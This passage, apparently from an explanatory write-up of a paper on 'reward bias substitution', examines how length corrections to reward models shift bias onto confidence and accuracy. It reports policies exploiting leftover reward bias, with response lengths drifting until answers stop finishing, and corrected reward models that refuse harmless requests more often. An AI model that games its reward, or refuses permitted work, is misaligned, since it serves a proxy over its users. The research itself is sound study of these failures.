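A simple model shows how a correction can change traits that it doesn't target. Suppose the starting model's answers vary in length, confidence and accuracy, and that each trait follows a bell curve. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum of the three. Training with the usual KL penalty then leaves the spread of each trait unchanged and moves the averages by

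$$\Delta\mu = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\beta}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the traits vary together in the starting model's answers. If a correction removes a length weight of $w_L$, the average of any trait $j$ changes by

$$-\frac{\Sigma_{jL}\, w_L}{\beta}$$

Suppose the variances, the length weight and $\beta$ all equal 1, and length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and +0.3 with accuracy. Removing the length weight then lowers length by 1 standard deviation, raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers accuracy by 0.3. Confidence and accuracy change even though the reward's weights on them don't, because the policy no longer favours long answers, which tended to be less confident and more accurate.

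Those changes are relative to a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. The next table instead shows the averages relative to the starting model, and adds a case where the penalty is twice as large as the bias. It leaves out the reward's other weights, which would shift every row by the same amount.

| Length weight | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
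| 0 (bias removed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (penalty too large) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Removing the right amount only undoes the side effects of the length bonus. The GRPO experiment looks more like the last row, because the strongest penalty made answers shorter, more confident and less accurate than the starting model's. If so, a smaller penalty might have avoided the damage.

Whether removing the length weight raises or lowers accuracy depends on the starting model. If its longer answers tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.3, removing the weight would raise accuracy by 0.3. This could happen with a model that often starts with the right conclusion and then switches to a wrong one as it continues.

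### Naming the outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by whether they change the true quality of the trained policy's answers and whether they change any unwanted trait other than the one they target.

| True quality | No other unwanted trait changes | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
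| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The team classifies the strongest penalty in its experiment as harmful bias substitution because accuracy fell and confidence rose. Only the small rise in confidence points to substitution rather than overcorrection, since overcorrection would explain the much larger fall in accuracy equally well.

Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction would help. Or length may have been a proxy for useful content, such as the warning about `--hard`, so that even a small correction reduces the reward for that content. The developer can distinguish the two by testing the correction at several partial strengths. If one of these gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong.

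The classification counts movement in either direction, so a policy that became less sycophantic as its quality rose would be a "contaminated" success, even though few developers would object to that change.

Whether a correction works can also depend on the data used to estimate it. Human raters and language-model judges may associate length with other traits differently, so a correction fitted to one group's choices could succeed where one fitted to the other's fails. The paper treats this dependence on the data as a separate kind of failure.

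### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench score a reward model on a set of answers collected in advance. The paper's first theorem is that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

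The proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score on the test set is the same in all four cases. The models differ only in which traits occur together in their own answers. The table adapts the proof to the numbers in the worked example, again removing a length weight of 1.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
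|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Adding more answers to the test set or labelling more traits in it doesn't solve the problem, because the missing information is about answers the policy will write later. Length-controlled AlpacaEval judges a trained policy's own answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But it gives only a single win rate, which doesn't show whether confidence or sycophancy changed.

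The theorem shows that a fixed test set can fail, but not that it usually does. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) in which reward-model accuracy on RewardBench correlated with results at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. A developer can reasonably use such a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but needs other evidence to show that a correction worked.

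The second theorem is that a developer can determine the outcome of a correction by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then comparing their true quality and their averages on every unwanted trait. This follows almost directly from how the team defined the outcomes. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality and knowing which traits to include.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't reflect the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still ranks every pair of answers the same way. But under the KL-penalised objective, halving the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy moves less from its starting point. The correction might then appear to help only because training was weaker. GRPO avoids part of this problem because it divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels any constant that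 multiplies all the scores.

### Two published corrections, re-tested

The team also re-tested Huang and colleagues' calibration and the probe repair from *One Bias After Another*. They used that paper's reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of the answers chosen after each correction against those chosen before it, so 50% means no change.

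| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After probe repair | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

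Calibration almost removed the correlation across all prompts combined. Within each prompt, however, it switched all three Skywork models from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. It also strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's existing preference for short answers.

On GSM8K, calibration had the opposite effect. All five reward models ended up favouring longer answers to the same problem, and for the four newer ones the correlation between score and length was further from zero than before. AllenAI-Llama-8B's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. One likely reason is that hard maths problems tend to get long answers and low scores. The average score then falls as length increases, and because calibration subtracts that average, it favours the longer answers to every problem.

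AllenAI-Llama-8B also chose worse answers after the probe repair, even though the repair left its scores almost uncorrelated with length.

These results show that a correction can overshoot, but not that it shifts the bias to another trait, because the team didn't measure other traits in the chosen answers. Most of the win rates are within two percentage points of 50%. The comparison may favour the probe repair, which three of the team helped to develop. The comparison also doesn't contradict the gains Huang and colleagues reported, which came from training policies on different reward models.

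### Thirty works without the deciding measurement

The team surveyed 30 works on correcting reward models and preference training, and found that none had enough evidence to show a successful mitigation by the team's definition. In five, the answers got worse in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the team's own retest. Twelve others, including *ODIN*, reported that trained policies or selected answers had improved, but didn't measure enough other traits to rule out that the bias had shifted to one of them. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

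Length-regularised DPO is one of the five. Park and colleagues reported that its effect on win rates at the same $\beta$ was not statistically significant. In one setting for Reddit summaries, however, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%, a drop the survey estimates is significant. With 256 comparisons per policy, the drop is about two and a half standard errors. But this was one of several settings, each with a single training run, so the drop could still be partly luck.

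The survey shows that the bias could have shifted to another trait unnoticed, but not that it did. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, and few measured any trait besides length. Among those few, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that their corrected reward model chose refusals to harmless requests slightly more often than the uncorrected one, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

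Another study suggests that the direction of a shift is hard to predict. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a length penalty and found that the win rate still declined late in training. They described the remaining problem as overly cautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence. They gave examples but did not measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common.

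The paper recommends that anyone proposing a correction do the following:

1. Train a policy, or run best-of-N, with both the original and the corrected reward, and compare the quality of the answers using a measure that is independent of the reward.
2. Report how length, confidence and sycophancy change, and list any other traits checked.
3. Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families.
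4. Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.
5. If quality doesn't improve, try weaker versions of the correction.

The third step probably takes the most compute, since it at least doubles the number of training runs. The second takes little by comparison, because many teams already train the two policies they would need and could measure confidence by asking both some factual questions.

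### A corrected score that made responses longer

Even a careful correction may stop working once a policy trains on it. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The reward came from a second model, a critic, which predicts whether a response will turn out to be correct. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic tended to give longer ones lower scores (a correlation of −0.43). A policy trained on these raw scores shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps.

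To correct the bias, the team estimated how the score changed with length, separately for right and wrong responses, then subtracted that change. This avoids a weakness of calibration by preserving the difference in score between right and wrong responses. But the policies still exploited the remaining bias, and their responses became shorter or longer over training, depending on how strongly the team had corrected the score. In one run, almost no responses eventually finished within the token limit.

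Training on the corrected score raised accuracy at first. One policy reached 29.2% on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, compared with 25.0% for the best result from ordinary PPO trained on known answers. But every policy trained on the corrected score then got worse as its response length drifted. Li and colleagues found that in the run where the policy stopped finishing its responses, the critic also became less accurate, because it was now scoring responses unlike those it had learned from.

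Replacing the corrected score with a pass or a fail solved the problem. Once a response passes, changing its length can't raise its reward. Average length then stayed within 13% of its starting value, and after 300 steps the policy scored 41.1% on average across four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO.

A threshold suits maths better than open-ended questions. After calibration, the wrong git answer scored 0.7 and the other three scored at least 1.0, so with a pass mark of 0.9 only the wrong answer fails. Adding padding to a passing answer would not raise its reward, but neither would adding the warning. The maths responses are also mostly reasoning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the length of chat answers.

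### Limits of the evidence, and replies

Twelve training runs provide most of the evidence that a length correction can shift training to another trait and reduce accuracy. All used the same small policy, reward model and set of prompts, and the accuracy and calibration results depend on one language model's grading. Larger models may recall the answers more reliably, or may hedge differently.

The fixed penalty was also crude, because the team didn't base it on an estimate of how much Skywork-Llama-8B favoured length. Other methods have done better on tests with known answers. Weng and colleagues' length bonus changed instruction-following scores by about 1 point at most, and Zhao and colleagues' corrected reward slightly raised them. So correcting for length doesn't always do harm, though neither study tested whether the policy had become overconfident.

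The team can reply that length-regularised DPO uses the same kind of fixed penalty, so developers do train models this way. The first theorem also doesn't depend on the experiment. A developer with a better correction still can't establish from a fixed test set that it will improve a particular policy.

A harder problem is choosing which traits to measure. A developer who checks length, confidence and sycophancy can show only that the bias didn't shift to confidence or sycophancy. It could have shifted to bold text, flattery or a trait nobody has named. The team acknowledges this and recommends claiming only that the bias didn't shift to any of the traits measured.

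Developers must also decide which traits are unwanted. Confidence is useful when the answer is right. For example, a plain command helps a reader who wants to undo a commit more than one surrounded by doubts. In the experiment, confidence rose while accuracy fell, so readers would have had more reason to trust answers that were more often wrong. The same rise in confidence might have been an improvement if accuracy had also risen.
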